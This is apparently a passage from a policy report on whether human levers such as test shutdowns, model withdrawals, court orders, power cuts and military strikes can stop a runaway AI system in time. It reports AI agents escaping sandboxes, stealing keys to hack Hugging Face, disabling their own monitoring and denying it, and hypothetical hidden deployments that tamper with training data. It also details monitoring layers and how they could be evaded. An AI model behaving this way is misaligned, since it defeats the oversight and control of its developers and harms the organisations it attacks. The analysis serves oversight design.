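| NATO Response Force, 2022 | NATO activates its defence plans (25 February) | The first French troops reach Romania (28 February) | 3 days |
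| Israeli reserves, first complete units | Hamas attacks (7 October 2023) | The units arrive in the area | About 5 h |
| Israeli reserves, 300,000 people | The call-up begins (7 October 2023) | The army reports that it has called them up (9 October) | 48 h |
| Russian reserves, 300,000 people | The call-up begins (21 September 2022) | The defence minister reports its completion (28 October) | 37 days |

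An Israeli army spokesman gave the 48-hour figure and said that Israel had never mobilised so many reservists so quickly (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Heimann (2023) says in *Mobilizing the Reserves* that the full mobilisation took only a few hours. The two accounts may differ because calling people up, getting them to their units and equipping them are separate steps. Hamas and its allies had killed most of their roughly 1,200 victims by the end of the first day. The call-up came too late to prevent those deaths, but it helped Israel regain control of the area.

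Russia's figure depends even more on what counts as completion. The Kremlin's *Meeting with Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu* (2022) records the minister's report that the call-up had met its target of 300,000. But only 82,000 of them had gone to the war, and the other 218,000 were still training, according to Meduza's *Shoigu tells Putin mobilization is complete* (2022). Earlier, on 14 October, more than three weeks after the call-up began, Russia had drafted 223,000 people, and 16,000 of them (about 7%) were carrying out military tasks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin* (2022).

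The Royal Australian Air Force notes that many Russians fled the country to avoid the draft. Israel had advantages that most countries lack. It is small, its reservists already belong to units, and most of them wanted to join after an attack on their country.

A call-up is too slow to stop an attack that lasts minutes or hours, but it might help in a longer emergency. For example, troops could be some of the thousands of people Vermeer thought it would take to physically disconnect the global internet, though technicians would have to tell them what to disconnect.

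### Weapons that fire automatically

Armed forces have used automatic weapons for decades against threats too fast for people to counter. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several that can choose and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. They include the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on warships, and the Patriot air defence system on land.

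The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying just above the sea might appear on a ship's radar when it is 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, it would hit the ship 83 seconds later. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile. At the same speed, that missile would have reached the ship in just over five seconds.

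In automatic mode, the Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them and fires. People decide beforehand when to use this mode, a form of pre-authorisation in which they exercise most of their judgement before a missile appears. They can still order the gun to stop, but a supervisor who needed three seconds to understand what was happening would have about two left to intervene.

Other systems leave people even less time to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, defeats incoming rockets within milliseconds. Some systems fire within seconds of detecting the artillery shells and rockets they are designed to shoot down.

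These systems are well suited to running automatically because the threat is narrow and easy to measure. An object approaching a warship at 300 metres per second is probably a missile. The older ones also follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired. Weapons that rely on machine learning are harder to predict, especially in conditions that differ from their training data.

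### Errors with and without enough time

In March 2003 a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the Patriot crew had waited.

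More time doesn't always prevent a mistake. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had enough time to read the ship's Aegis display, which correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but under stress they misread or misreported it as descending towards them.

Experiments have found problems when people have little time to decide and when they rely on computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. The drivers needed at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less.

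In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students with an aid that failed to report those events responded correctly to 59%. They had the same gauges but had come to rely on the computer. Because of this tendency, called automation bias, a person can approve a machine's mistake even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

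### The 2026 debate over a minimum decision time

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, and commanders could waive it when they had an operational need.

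The group argues that without a delay, people approve recommendations they don't understand. It chose five seconds because that falls between the three and seven seconds in the driving studies. But a driver looking up at the road has a different task from an officer deciding whether a distant boat is hostile, so the studies are better evidence for having some delay than for making it five seconds.

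The group also argues against a much higher minimum by citing research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to identify targets in combat. But the delay in that research made the information out of date, whereas an operator who waits five seconds can still receive new information. The research therefore provides little evidence about how long an operator should have to think.

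The strongest objection is that opponents may not wait for human review. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues, mainly about cyber operations, that such review is a structural disadvantage against an enemy whose machines act without human approval. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. The tracker's average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. If a person takes a day to approve a repair, attackers may exploit the flaw first.

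The article doesn't call for full autonomy in lethal decisions, but it raises the concern that human review can cause delay without making anyone safer. It cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from the AI system Lavender without being able to check those targets properly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that five seconds could be a disadvantage if China or Russia used faster weapons, but argues that existing systems already have delays and that the exemptions cover the cases in which speed matters most. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the target moves. In five seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres, which will often leave time to shoot it down. A missile at 300 metres per second travels 1.5 kilometres in that time, so the rule would be dangerous without an exemption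 for missiles.

A five-second minimum would be harder to apply to many targets at once. If a system recommended 100 attacks together and the five seconds covered all of them, one operator would have a twentieth of a second for each. If the operator had to spend five seconds on each in turn, the decisions would take more than eight minutes. A minimum time protects human judgement only if there is also a limit on how many decisions one person has to make.

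Having more time to decide doesn't by itself make people careful. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites research that heavy use of AI weakens people's awareness of their own thinking, such as whether they are too tired or know too little to decide well. The article argues that controlling autonomous weapons requires measures to strengthen that awareness.

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a different case for delay in the university's *The Politics of Speed*. In his scenario, one country's AI system might predict an attack and move that country's forces into a defensive position. The other country's system could classify this as preparation for an attack and respond, which would seem to confirm the first prediction. Marwala calls the result a "flash war" and wants deliberate pauses in areas such as diplomacy and nuclear command.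 A pause could benefit both sides, because neither wants an accidental war, but each would have to trust the other to wait.

Governments are far from agreeing on such rules. The US, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI, according to the Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports sharp divisions at United Nations talks in March, which were meant to prepare recommendations for a conference in November.

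In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft text from those talks. The draft calls for limits on what types of target a weapon can attack, and on where, how often and for how long it can attack. These limits would still restrict the weapon after somebody activates it, so they could help even when each attack is too fast for a person to review.

US policy may be moving away from requiring human judgment. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much time that judgment needs. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a Pentagon memo from January apparently dropped the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation still described the directive as current policy in its article on the five-second rule.

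### What a strike can do to software

Armed forces need to know a target's location to fire a missile at it, and an attack over the internet often doesn't reveal one. Hugging Face, for example, didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after locking them out. A strike on the apparent source could hit a company whose computers the agents had taken over.

Even a strike on the right location destroys only the copies at that site. Copying a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second takes slightly less time than the 15-minute flight of a missile from a nearby submarine, and far less than the hour or more a Tomahawk takes to fly 1,000 kilometres. If the system had a warning and suitable chips waiting elsewhere, it could finish copying itself before the missile arrived. An earlier backup at another site would survive even without a warning.

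A strike could still reduce what the system can do. Destroying a data center that held most of its specialised chips would stop most of its copies, and replacing the chips could take the system a long time. This would matter most against a system that needed thousands of copies to cause harm, and much less if a few surviving copies could do the same damage.

Officials would have little reason to bomb a site they could enter. Staff or troops inside could disconnect the network and shut off the power, which would preserve the logs that investigators need to find other copies of the AI system. A bomb would probably destroy those logs, along with services that other customers depend on.

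A strike makes more sense when armed guards or a hostile government keep people out of a data center. But attacking a data center in another country could start a war, so the leaders who had to approve it would want strong evidence that the AI system was there and that no safer option would work. Gathering that evidence might take days, even if a missile could be launched within minutes.

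## The argument that human levers are too slow

Some writers conclude from the speed of AI agents that people couldn't stop a dangerous system in time. In terms of response times and critical windows, the argument runs:

1. An AI system outside human control could make its position irreversible within some critical window.
2. Every lever takes longer than that window.
3. People can't shorten the levers, combine them or use them earlier.
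4. Therefore every lever fails.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But premise 2 covers every lever, so one lever that works in time is enough to refute it. The premises also have to be about the same window. An AI system is more likely to entrench itself in six months than in six hours, but the longer window also gives people more time to use a lever. If a takeover would last months, the fact that courts can't act within hours doesn't show that they are too slow to stop it.

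### Who makes the argument

AI Impacts sets out a broad version of the argument, about the pace of events in general. Advanced AI may change technology and society very quickly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster changes leave them with less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future that people don't help to choose would probably be bad for them. The entry also lists objections, including that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies did, and that it will probably make it faster to detect and respond to risks.

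The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a narrower claim about the July 2026 break-in. In a passage quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that events moved "far too fast for a human-driven response" and that Hugging Face could hope to keep pace only by using its own AI. That is true of the theft of the first keys, but a person who had seen an alert could have responded during the eleven and a half hours before the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

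Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three independent investigators of the break-in, worries more about agents that stay hidden than about agents that move fast. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she describes a "rogue deployment". Agents that had gained an employee's level of access to an AI company's systems could secretly start more agents, perhaps 100, 1,000 or even 10,000, and switch off their monitoring. Whenever the company trained a new model, they could try to recruit it or tamper with its training data. Meanwhile, the company would be giving more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces would be coming to depend on its models.

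Cotra thinks agents might already be able to establish such a deployment. If they can't, she thinks they quite likely will be able to within six months, unless companies improve their security dramatically. She accepts that a slower takeover would give people more chances to notice it, but says it isn't obvious that they would catch one that took twice as long.

In her scenario the levers fail because nobody knows to use them. If the hidden agents removed every observable sign until their position was secure, the critical window would have zero length, and even an instant lever would be too late. If they left signs that nobody read, the window might last for months but close before anyone detected the agents.

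The agents in the July incident were much less careful. Cotra says they barely thought about people, and that those active on 19 July were so "loud" that OpenAI noticed them and shut them down. She thinks this may have been chance. If the agents had read that people, rather than an automatic scorer, would check their work, they might have tried to fool people instead.

### How quickly could an AI system entrench itself?

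The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but gradually, as electricity did. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, each of which takes time: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and society adapts.

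Experiments can take time too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for problems to arise in real-world use. People may also be reluctant to be test subjects while developers fix the faults.

An escaped AI system would face some of the same obstacles, since it would need chips and the money to rent them. A system trying to cause physical harm would need more. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that even someone with the right information for a biological attack would need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Each of these requirements gives people a chance to intervene.

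The same essay concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital might take years to approve an AI tool, but an agent that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval. The slow spread of AI through the economy is therefore weak evidence that an attack would be slow. The need for chips, money and laboratory work is better evidence.

Those needs could also become less of an obstacle. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and thinks very capable systems could persuade officials to reduce bureaucracy.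 It accepts that factories and robots present more barriers, but thinks these can be overcome.

The group also disputes that learning from the real world has to be slow. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The group infers that the delay came from how inefficiently the cars' software learned, and that future systems could learn faster. The comparison shows that faster learning is possible, but not how soon AI systems could achieve it. Teenagers also start driving lessons with years of experience of how objects and people move.

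In Cotra's scenario, hidden agents would get around the limits more directly, because an AI company would unknowingly supply their chips, electricity and money. A small deployment might be hard to spot. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents in August 2026, so 1,000 hidden ones would have added only about 3%. Ten thousand would have added a third, which somebody checking computing use ought to notice.

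But this route would probably take many months, because the hidden agents have to wait for the company to train better models and for governments to become dependent on them. The claim that an AI system could entrench itself is therefore most plausible over long periods, when most human levers also have time to work. To entrench itself within a few hours, the system would need somewhere to run and something irreversible to do almost as soon as it escaped.

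### How much grows during a delay

If an AI system spreads by copying itself, the cost of a delay depends on its doubling time. During a delay L, a quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table applies this to four delays. They include the roughly five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July to get from the alert to the first stop, and the nine days the FAA took to ground the Boeing 787 after a battery fire in Boston.

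| Delay | Doubling time of 1 week | Doubling time of 1 day | Doubling time of 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.4 |
| 5.5 hours | 1.02 | 1.2 | 45 |
| 1 day | 1.1 | 2 | 17 million |
| 9 days | 2.4 | 512 | Impossible |

If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 20% more to stop after five and a half hours than at the start, and 45 times as many if it doubled every hour. The last entry would be a 66-digit number, but the system would run out of chips long before then. Exponential growth describes only the early part of an outbreak, and even the Slammer worm's spread began to slow after a few minutes.

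The formula can also give the longest delay that responders can afford. If they can still cope after the number of copies has grown by a factor of K, that delay is

L = d × log₂(K)

Suppose an outbreak starts with one copy and responders can find and stop about 1,000. The outbreak reaches that size after about ten doublings, which takes ten hours if the number doubles every hour and ten days if it doubles every day. A much larger team that could stop a million copies would gain only another ten doublings. Responders would gain the same amount of time by making each doubling take twice as long, so slowing the growth can be worth more than adding staff.

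Nobody has published a doubling time for an AI system copying itself outside a test, so the columns are only illustrations. The formula is also a poor guide to a rogue deployment inside a company, which might stay the same size for months to avoid attention.

### Nine levers and three windows

Testing whether every lever is too slow requires specific windows. The three below are illustrations, not measurements, and each starts at the first observable sign:

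- **Six hours:** agents have stolen powerful credentials and are about to copy a model to chips waiting elsewhere.
- **Three weeks:** an escaped system is earning money and renting chips, and will soon have too many copies to find.
- **Six months:** hidden agents inside an AI company are gaining influence over each new model.

In the next table, "yes" means the typical time fits the window, "best case" means only the fastest time does, and "no" means neither does. The table assumes that somebody notices the first sign at once and that the lever's conditions are met. Some times start from an order, a notice or a target's coordinates and leave out the time spent deciding beforehand, which makes those levers look faster than they are. The typical times are often based on one or two cases.

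| Lever | Fastest | Typical | Conditions | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator ends its own test runs | Within 1 h, from noticing to isolating the machines (UK AI Security Institute) | 5 h 34 min, from alert to first stop (OpenAI, July 2026) | It controls the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company withdraws a model | About 4 h 40 min, from government order to loss of access (Claude Fable 5) | About 4 days, from full release to full withdrawal (GPT-4o) | Executives agree and resellers cooperate | Best case | Yes | Yes |
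| A supplier cuts off a customer | Just over 1 day, from notice to suspension (Parler) | Under 5 days, from notice to loss of access (Windsurf) | It knows which accounts to close | No | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator issues an emergency order | Under 1 day, from disclosure to deadline (SolarWinds) | 11 days, from fault to block (ChatGPT in Italy) | It has the power and the company obeys | No | Yes | Yes |
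| A court issues an urgent order | Just over 2 days, from ultimatum to block (X in Brazil) | Weeks or months, from request to preliminary injunction | Someone within its reach can carry out the order | No | Best case | Yes |
| A legislature passes a law | 16 days, from the company's announcement to legal effect (UK steel law) | 20 months, from proposal to signature (EU average) | Legislators agree that the danger is urgent | No | Best case | Best case |
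| A grid operator cuts off a data center | 24 h, from the cut until generators run out of fuel | Up to 48 h, between the same events | The site is known and gets no more fuel | No | Yes | Yes |
| A government cuts a country's internet | Minutes, from public warning to loss of traffic (Afghanistan) | Under 18 h, from order to loss of traffic (Uganda) | It controls the network operators | Best case | Yes | Yes |
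| Armed forces strike a site | About 12 min, from receiving coordinates to dropping bombs (Baghdad, 2003) | About 3 days, from the start of planning to the strike | The location is known and leaders approve | Best case | Yes | Yes |

As stated, premise 2 is false for all three windows. Even within six hours, an operator can usually end its own test runs, though the time OpenAI took in July would have left only 26 minutes to spare. An emergency power-off button or an automatic trigger can be faster.

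But a lever can be fast enough and still fail because its conditions aren't met. Proponents could therefore revise premise 2 to "every lever *able to reach the system* takes longer than the window."

The revised premise is still false for a system that runs only on its developer's servers. It is probably true for one that has already spread and needs only six more hours. The developer can't shut down copies running elsewhere, responders can't bomb copies they haven't located, and an internet shutdown leaves the copies running. If the system needs three more weeks, whether the premise is true depends on how quickly responders can find the copies.

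### Can people respond faster, or together?

Premise 3 is the least plausible part of the argument, because people have already shortened some response times. For example, OpenAI's time from alert to stop fell by more than half between July and September.

It is less clear whether AI can shorten responses further. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the July incident tested the idea that people will have plenty of AI on their side, and the idea "came up short". But the evidence is mixed. AI helped Hugging Face analyse the attack, but only after about two days had passed, whereas OpenAI's monitoring system raised its September alert within 15 minutes.

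Defenders also have to be able to trust the AI that helps them. Cotra says her team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the July incident and had no protection against the model lying or deliberately doing poor work. Hidden agents might tamper with such a model, and investigators might mistake its errors for ordinary carelessness. The agents in the July incident also did not inform on each other. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that they considered notifying people in only six of the 1,300 transcripts.

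A fast lever that can't stop a system by itself may also give a slower one time to act. In the outbreak that starts with one copy, doubles every hour and becomes unmanageable at about 1,000 copies, there are 32 copies after five hours. If cloud providers then stop renting chips to new customers, and the doubling time rises to a day, the system needs another five days to reach 1,024. The time available to stop it grows from ten hours to more than five days, which is enough for a court order as fast as Brazil's.

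Adding levers helps less if they all depend on the same warning. If five levers each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. If they all depended on one alarm with a 50% chance of failing, they would fail together at least half the time. A rogue deployment that interfered with a company's monitoring would delay regulators and courts as well as the company's own engineers.

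### Using levers before an incident

Some warnings arrive early enough for people to act before the critical window opens. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the July break-in, and there were signs outside the company too. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that in May and June, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Independent researchers didn't publish evidence of the edits until 4 September. OpenAI also confirmed in September that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the break-in.

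Kapoor and Narayanan want people to use this kind of time to make society more resilient by fixing weak computer systems at schools, hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic biological material, and building early warning systems. These measures take effect before an attack, so they don't have to match its speed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that they depend on ordinary policymaking, which is slow in the US government because so many people can block a decision. AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would work against much more capable systems.

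The political response to the break-in shows how slowly a warning can lead to new protections. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to 80,000 Hours. Thirty House Democrats sent the company 23 questions 20 days after the disclosure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI 44 days after it, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation after 51 days. None of these steps gave anyone a new power to stop an AI system.

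If Cotra is right that agents will probably be able to hide inside a company within six months, a new law that took the EU's average of 20 months would come about 14 months late. In the meantime, the EU could still use its existing powers over AI companies, and the companies could act themselves. Cotra also says the July incident might be the clearest warning people ever get, because later agents may hide better.

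### What a week's earlier detection would change

The main table assumes immediate detection, but in July OpenAI took 11 days and 12 hours from the agents' first internet access to the alert. With a delay that long, the three-week window would leave nine and a half days for everything else. Detecting the problem a week earlier would leave sixteen and a half, and two entries would change:

| Lever, three-week window | Detection after 11.5 days | Detection after 4.5 days |
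|---|---|---|
| A regulator issues an emergency order | Best case | Yes |
| A legislature passes a law | No | Best case |

The law would fit with only about half a day to spare. The faster levers fit either way, and an ordinary preliminary injunction would still usually be too slow. Detection after either four and a half or eleven and a half days would be too late for a six-hour window. With a six-month window, a one-week difference in detection time doesn't affect any entry, but detecting a hidden deployment after one month instead of seven would affect all of them.

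Detecting the real incident a week earlier would also have prevented only some of the harm. If OpenAI's alert had come at 12:03 on 12 July and its staff had taken as long as they did on 19 July, they would have started stopping the test runs at 17:37. This was a day before the agents' last recorded actions at Hugging Face, when they were still copying its source code. Keeping the tests closed would probably also have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems a week later. But the agents had shared Hugging Face's production keys on the morning of 11 July, about a day and a half before staff would have started stopping the runs.

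## Ways to shorten the response, and what false alarms cost

Each remedy shortens a particular stage of the response, so the most useful one depends on which stage is slowest. For OpenAI in July 2026, the slowest stage was detection, which took 11 days and 12 hours.

### Using AI to detect problems

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring into several layers, most of which use AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how they work. Small programs called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, both for flagged activity and for a random 5% of the rest. If the reviewer finds anything suspicious, an AI investigator looks at the wider context, such as the purpose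 of the test, and can run code to examine the evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists one more automated investigation before a person responds.

OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs straight to the reviewer, skipping the probes, and the reviewer checks it at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If checks came exactly every 30 minutes, a sign that appeared at a random moment would go unchecked for 15 minutes on average. An agent can generate 72,000 tokens in that time at 80 tokens per second.

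OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is much faster than 11 and a half days, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring. The figures also depend on what counts as the escape. Agents reached the internet more than 76 hours before the first loss at Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably measured from a later event.

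Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. A company that relies on AI for detection therefore needs at least one monitor that its agents can't change.

### Agreeing on rules for attribution

A company can quickly trace an action to one of its own agents if every agent's activity is labeled. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets a unique ID, which it must include in every request for model output. An engineer who knows the ID can stop that job without stopping the others. Research jobs that use agents must also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument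 that the work is safe enough.

Companies have no such common label for each other's agents. Hugging Face locked out its attackers on 13 July, but a week passed before it and OpenAI realised that their cases were connected. They might have found out sooner if they had already agreed whom to contact and what evidence to exchange, such as server names and stolen keys. Governments have a similar arrangement under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires each member country to keep a contact point available day and night.

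Agents can also identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can check where they come from. But an agent that has escaped from a test has no reason to sign its requests.

Rules can also set how much proof each action needs, with much less for blocking an attacker than for bombing a foreign data center.

### Giving permission in advance

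Pre-authorisation shortens the decision stage because people do most of the deciding before the emergency. In US nuclear power plants, for example, control room operators can shut down the reactor without asking the plant's managers.

A useful permission specifies the condition, the action, who may take it and how long it lasts. A company might let the on-call engineer stop every test in an environment for 24 hours if an agent in it reaches the internet. The engineer would then only have to check whether the agent had reached the internet.

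Permission alone may not be enough, because a nervous employee can still wait. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default. Defaults matter most at night and at weekends, when fewer people are available to discuss a difficult case.

### Stopping without a person

An automatic trigger can remove the wait for a decision and most of the execution latency. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output stops no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. A monitoring system can send the stop request itself, after which Control Room refuses the job any further output. Most of the delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle many requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

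At 80 tokens per second, an agent can generate 2,800 tokens in 35 seconds. In July, OpenAI took between 6 and 30 hours after the first stop to block all new test runs, so Control Room should save a lot of time at that stage. Control Room alone wouldn't have shortened the 5 hours and 34 minutes that staff spent investigating before the first stop.

Control Room stops the model's output but not necessarily everything the agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the surrounding research program may continue without the model.

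If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. This prevents agents from continuing unsupervised, but a fault in one service could halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI has in effect accepted some needless stops in order to miss fewer necessary ones.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On 2 September the company told two House Democrats that it was building automated shutdown, but people still decided when to shut systems down at that point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Control Room now lets software order a stop and enforce it. But OpenAI hasn't announced that every severe alert leads to a stop without human involvement, so it seems to have only partly reached its goal.

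Outsiders can't yet judge how well the system works. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

OpenAI also has an automatic trigger for some of its customers' agents. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, the trigger can stop a conversation when an agent appears to misinterpret its instructions in an important matter, such as deleting data. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the deletion may be complete before the stop. Depending on how the customer connects to the model, the monitoring may only produce a warning, and one kind of connection isn't monitored. Customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so they can lose work in progress because of a false alarm.

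### Slowing the AI system

Limits on the AI system can lengthen the critical window instead of shortening the response. For example, since October 2024 UK banks have had up to 72 extra hours to hold a payment when they have good reason to suspect fraud. An investigator who needs a day to check the payment can still stop it.

AI companies can limit how many actions an agent takes per minute, how much it spends, or how fast data leaves the servers that hold its weights. They can also keep agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes sandboxes among its protections during research. Sandboxes no longer help once agents escape, and in July agents got out of OpenAI's repaired sandbox in about three hours.

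Limits built into chips could slow an AI system that had already escaped. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If each authorisation lasted a day, a stolen chip would stop within a day even if nobody could find it. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need to resist sophisticated attacks, and countries would have to agree to put it in all the most advanced chips.

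These limits also slow legitimate work, and they do so every day. The company pays for them even if no emergency ever comes.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

In his May 2026 framework, Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit breakers mainly for accidents, which include coordination that nobody intended. He wants people to respond to an adversary by escalating in steps, with more senior officials authorising each more severe step. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

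| Class | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data center | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denying the system computing power, an international response |
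| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

His main reason is that breaking the connections that sustain an accident ends it, while an adversary adapts. A circuit breaker is designed for a quick reset, and resetting it would release an adversary that had been waiting. He therefore wants each escalating measure to stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He also thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political opposition, because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them.

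He is also cautious because of false alarms, since a faulty sensor could trigger an automatic power shutdown across a country and kill many people. He thinks circuit breakers generally don't suit Class 2, though he allows for ones with extreme thresholds if people have lost the ability to act themselves.

But responders must know which kind of incident they face before they can choose. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart. The July agents show how hard this could be. They deliberately worked around OpenAI's controls, as an adversary would, but they were trying to fool a scorer, and nobody had planned their coordination. Waiting to determine which kind of incident it was would have given the agents more time.

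Escalation could also be too slow against the systems that most require a fast response. Gruetzemacher himself describes a brief phase in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet copied itself elsewhere. If that phase lasts an hour, officials would hardly have time to get through several levels of authorisation. Automatically cutting the system's network connection might stop it, even if a cleverer system would have evaded the trigger.

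Gruetzemacher's argument about false alarms suggests that it would be better to decide which responses are automatic by how much damage the response does, whatever the AI system intends. For both accidents and adversaries, an automatic trigger makes sense for a small, reversible stop, while people should authorise a large shutdown. His own list partly fits this rule, since several of his larger measures against accidents would need a regulator's order or cooperation between countries.

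### When to stop before confirming an alarm

Suppose a company receives an alarm that has a probability p of being real. It can stop the system at once or wait for confirmation. A needless stop costs F, and waiting costs D if the alarm is real. The expected cost is therefore (1 − p)F for stopping at once and pD for waiting. Both figures leave out the cost of stopping a system that really is dangerous, because it is the same either way.

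Stopping at once is better when

p > F / (F + D)

If F is 1 and D is 99, the threshold is 1 / 100, or 1%. The company should stop at once even if 98 out of 100 such alarms are false. If stopping costs more, the company needs to be more confident that the alarm is real. The examples below use invented costs and show only roughly how the options compare.

| Cost of a needless stop (F) | Example | Threshold when D = 99 |
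|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pausing one test run | 1% |
| 11 | Withdrawing a product for a day | 10% |
| 99 | Closing a data center that many customers use | 50% |
| 891 | Cutting the power to a region | 90% |

The same alarm can therefore justify pausing a test but not cutting off a region's electricity. Preparation can also change the threshold. Gruetzemacher wants governments to make supplies of food, medicine and power more resilient to emergency shutdowns, partly so that leaders will be more willing to order one. In the formula, these preparations reduce F.

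He also suggests that a measure becomes appropriate once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This rule is easy to explain, but it can lead people to wait too long, because a stop can't prevent damage that has already happened. The comparison should use the further harm that the stop would prevent.

Companies will find it harder to estimate p than to calculate the threshold, especially when real emergencies are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million agent runs are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so an alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being real, which is below even the 1% threshold.

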